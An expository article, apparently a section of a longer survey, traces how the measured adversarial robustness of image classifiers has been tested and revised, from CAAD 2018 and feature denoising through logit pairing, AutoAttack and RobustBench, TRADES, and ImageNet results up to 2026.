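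The untargeted result can also be compared directly with transfer attacks. In the team's own test under the CAAD 2018 rules, a ResNet-152 with four denoising blocks labelled 46.4% of images correctly under every one of the five best 2017 attacks at ε = 32. White-box attacks at ε = 16 reduced the published network's accuracy to 7.5%. Every image allowed at ε = 16 is also allowed at ε = 32, so white-box attacks at the contest's limit should be at least as effective. Qin and colleagues did not attack the contest's ResNeXt-101, but it had done no better than the ResNet-152 in the longer of its developers' two white-box tests.

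Feature denoising had come first in the white-box part of the ImageNet benchmark by Dong and colleagues, where the attacks were also untargeted, but it faced weak competitors. The other seven models were an ordinary network, four defenses that relied on filtering or randomness, ensemble adversarial training, and adversarial logit pairing.

### Was the budget too large?

Qin and colleagues suspect that no classifier can reasonably be expected to withstand attacks at ε = 16. An adversarial change is supposed to leave the picture looking the same to a person, but in their example, an attack on a photograph of a bobsled erased the curb beside it and added faint images to the white background. If an attack changes what the picture shows, some of the answers counted as mistakes are reasonable.

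This is a fair objection to reading 7.5% as the network's robustness to invisible changes. It applies even more to CAAD 2018, which allowed changes twice as large. But attackers in that contest could change the image just as much, and they were far less successful without the weights.

The LLR method also shows that the winners' way of training was not the best available at a smaller budget. For a perturbation δ, it measures how far the loss $\ell$ departs from a straight line:

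$$g(\delta) = \Big|\,\ell(x+\delta) - \big[\,\ell(x) + \nabla\ell(x)\cdot\delta\,\big]\Big|$$

If $\gamma$ is the largest value of $g$ within the budget, the triangle inequality gives

$$|\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x)| \;\le\; \left|\nabla\ell(x)\cdot\delta\right| + \gamma$$

Training keeps both terms on the right-hand side small, so no perturbation can raise the loss by much. For example, if the rise estimated from the slope is 0.5 and γ is 0.2, the true rise is at most 0.7. A small γ also rules out the curved loss surfaces that cause gradient masking.

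At ε = 4, LLR took two gradient steps per batch to find γ, while adversarial training used 30 steps per batch. Training with LLR took 7 hours instead of 36 on 128 of Google's TPU cores, and accuracy under attack was seven to eight percentage points higher. At ε = 16, LLR did no better under attack than the published networks and lost far more accuracy on unaltered pictures.

### The retest of adversarial logit pairing

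Adversarial logit pairing, the method behind one of the baselines in the Adversarial Vision Challenge, did far worse than the winners once outsiders attacked it. Harini Kannan and two organizers of the 2017 contest, Kurakin and Goodfellow, proposed it in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) and claimed the best white-box accuracy on ImageNet at the time. They reported 27.9% accuracy at ε = 16 under attacks with random targets, but only 1.5% for ordinary PGD training.

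In July 2018, the month the challenge opened, Engstrom and colleagues tested the ImageNet network that the inventors had released. The code came with a 20-step PGD attack. Raising the number of steps to 100 was enough to lower accuracy significantly, and the three researchers then wrote their own version and ran it for up to 1,000 steps:

| Attack at ε = 16 | Network's accuracy | Attack success |
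|---|---|---|
| Random target | 0.6% | 98.6% |
| Untargeted | 0.1% | 99.9% |

At this budget, the network was no more robust than one with ordinary training, although attacks needed more steps to defeat it. When the researchers plotted the loss around test images, they found that logit pairing sometimes made it bumpier and lowered it close to the original image, which slows an attack that follows the gradient. Extra steps removed nearly all of this network's accuracy, whereas they lowered the feature denoising network's accuracy by 13 points and then stopped helping.

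The inventors accepted the result but told Engstrom and colleagues that their own published figures came from other, unreleased models. Xie and colleagues say that the 27.9% was for an Inception v3, while the retest used a residual network. The retest therefore refutes the claim only for the released model, but no public evidence now supports the method at this budget.

Engstrom and colleagues note that, unlike standard PGD training, logit pairing uses a loss that depends partly on unaltered images and trains against attacks aimed at random targets. Neither difference seems sufficient to explain the collapse, since TRADES also has a loss term for unaltered images and Xie and colleagues also trained against attacks with random targets.

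Xie and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the 1.5% figure. Even their smaller ResNet-101, trained with PGD and without denoising blocks, kept 49.7% accuracy under the ten-step attack. The networks differed in other ways, but PGD training evidently could work on ImageNet with a good implementation and enough graphics cards.

The challenge baseline was a different network, trained on Tiny ImageNet, and the organizers measured it by L2 distance. So the ImageNet retest does not show how easily the baseline would have failed in the challenge.

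### AutoAttack and RobustBench

The logit pairing episode turned on how many steps an attack ran, and the feature denoising results on whether it had a target. Defenders made both choices when they tested their own work. In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that anyone can run without choosing step sizes by hand. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, list its parts:

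- APGD with the cross-entropy loss. APGD is a version of PGD that shortens its steps when it stops making progress.
- APGD with a targeted loss called DLR, for "difference of logits ratio".
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- Square Attack, a random search that queries the network and uses no gradients.

The DLR loss counters one simple form of gradient masking. Let $z_y$ be the logit of the right label, $z_t$ that of the target, and $z_{\pi_1} \ge z_{\pi_2} \ge \dots$ all the logits in descending order. The attack maximizes

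$$-\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4}\right)}$$

Suppose the logits are 10, 7, 4 and 2, with the first belonging to the right label and the second to the target. The loss is −3/7. If a defender multiplies every logit by 100, the network's answers and this loss stay the same, but the probability of the right label becomes so close to 1 that the computer could round the gradient of the cross-entropy loss to zero. AutoAttack also targets the wrong classes with the highest scores, so it does not waste effort on implausible ones.

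An image counts as correct only if all four white-box and query attacks fail on it. CAAD 2018 used the same all-or-nothing rule with 48 submissions.

RobustBench is a public ranking of defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its rules exclude defenses that make random choices or run an optimization loop when they classify an image, because such defenses often only make gradient attacks harder. These rules would exclude iyswim's random resizing.

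Any fixed test can overestimate the robustness of defenses that happen to suit it, so RobustBench also accepts results from attacks designed for a specific network and lists the lowest known accuracy. One network based on differential equations scored 71.3% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but adding perturbations transferred from the network it was built on lowered its accuracy to 64.2%. AutoAttack's figure is therefore an upper limit on robustness, though it is usually much closer to the true value than the figure from a defender's own PGD test.

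### TRADES on CIFAR-10

Petuum-CMU's TRADES method held up fairly well in such tests, though its inventors had overestimated their network's robustness by about four percentage points. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031, just under 8/255, they reported 56.6% accuracy under PGD, but RobustBench lists 53.1% under AutoAttack. Qin and colleagues got 53.4% with their untargeted attack and 52.6% with a stronger one that targets each of the nine wrong classes in turn.

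The first well-known PGD-trained network, which has the same architecture, scores 44.0% on RobustBench. This looks like a nine-point advantage for the TRADES loss, but much of it seems to come from other details of the training. Qin and colleagues trained networks with both methods, using a learning-rate schedule similar to the one TRADES had used. The table shows their results for a Wide ResNet-40-8 at ε = 8, with two kinds of activation function, the simple operation applied after each layer:

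| Activation | Training | Untargeted attack | All nine wrong classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | PGD | 52.3% | 46.9% |
| ReLU | TRADES | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| Softplus | PGD | 55.3% | 49.8% |
| Softplus | TRADES | 51.7% | 50.5% |

Under the stronger attack, TRADES led PGD training by four points with ReLU and by less than one with softplus, a smoother function. Under the weaker attack, PGD training led with both functions. The PGD-trained networks lost over five points under the stronger attack, while the TRADES networks lost about one, so the weaker attack had made PGD training look better than it was. Trying every wrong class is practical with ten classes, but Qin and colleagues estimated that it could take several days on 50 graphics cards with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and they left it out.

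These figures are for other models, not the contest entry, which was an ensemble trained on Tiny ImageNet and scored by L2 distance. The only white-box evidence for that ensemble comes from the organizers' retest, where it did only slightly better than the baselines. Success on CIFAR-10 also did not carry over easily to full ImageNet, where Qin and colleagues tried TRADES at ε = 4 and could not get competitive results.

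### ImageNet robustness in 2026

Researchers now usually test ImageNet networks at ε = 4, the smallest budget of the 2017 contest and one eighth of the budget in CAAD 2018. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the 30 ImageNet models on RobustBench. The best of them had 78.8% accuracy on unaltered images and 62.1% under AutoAttack. The newest model on the site dated from 2024.

The highest published accuracy under attack appears to be 71.0%, which Wang and colleagues reported in 2024, with 83.9% on unaltered images. The best networks that Qin and colleagues tested at ε = 4 in 2019 kept 47.0% accuracy under their untargeted attack. The two groups used different attacks and images, but a 24-point gap is too large for that to explain fully.

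The 71.0% network is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another through self-attention. It has about a billion parameters and trained on more than a billion captioned pictures from the web. Wang and colleagues kept the cost down by training in stages:

1. The network saw 5.12 billion training samples, shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels and altered with two steps of PGD. A fixed text encoder turned the captions into the targets it had to match.
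2. It then saw about 38 million samples at 224 × 224 pixels, altered with three steps.
3. A short final stage used 6.4 million samples at 336 × 336 pixels.

The total was about 12 times the computation used for the previous record of 59.6%. More varied images helped even without longer training. In a test with a smaller transformer and 20 steps of PGD, adding a larger ImageNet collection raised accuracy under attack from 54.7% to 56.1% with the same number of training samples.

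The network also kept 70.4% accuracy under L2 perturbations of up to 2, although it had trained only against L∞ attacks.

This recipe uses ordinary PGD training, without denoising blocks or the TRADES loss, even though one of the four researchers behind it, Cihang Xie, led the feature denoising work. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examined four strong ImageNet networks, two of them transformers and two convolutional. All four were also trained with PGD, using three steps at ε = 4.

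Transformers' robustness doesn't seem to come from self-attention, which they share with the denoising block (its weighted average is a form of self-attention). In Wang and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet alone, a ConvNeXt, a convolutional network without self-attention, kept 54.2% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, and a transformer of similar size kept 52.5%. The transformer did better only with larger networks and far more data.

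The leading ImageNet model on RobustBench also cleans up features, but in a different way. It is a Swin-L transformer with an operation called MeanSparse, added after adversarial training, which suppresses small variations of each feature around its average. Its reported accuracy under attack, 62.1%, may be too high. On CIFAR-10, an attack that used an approximate gradient for MeanSparse cut a network's accuracy to 73.1%, from the 75.3% measured with AutoAttack. That is below the top entry's 73.7%.

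Adversarially trained models are still less accurate on unaltered pictures than normally trained ones, but the gap is smaller than it was for the CAAD winners. According to Bunzel, the 30 ImageNet models were on average 8.5 points less accurate than normally trained networks of the same architecture, and one was slightly more accurate. Xie and colleagues lost 14 points. Part of the improvement is due to the smaller perturbation budget, because training against larger perturbations usually reduces accuracy more.
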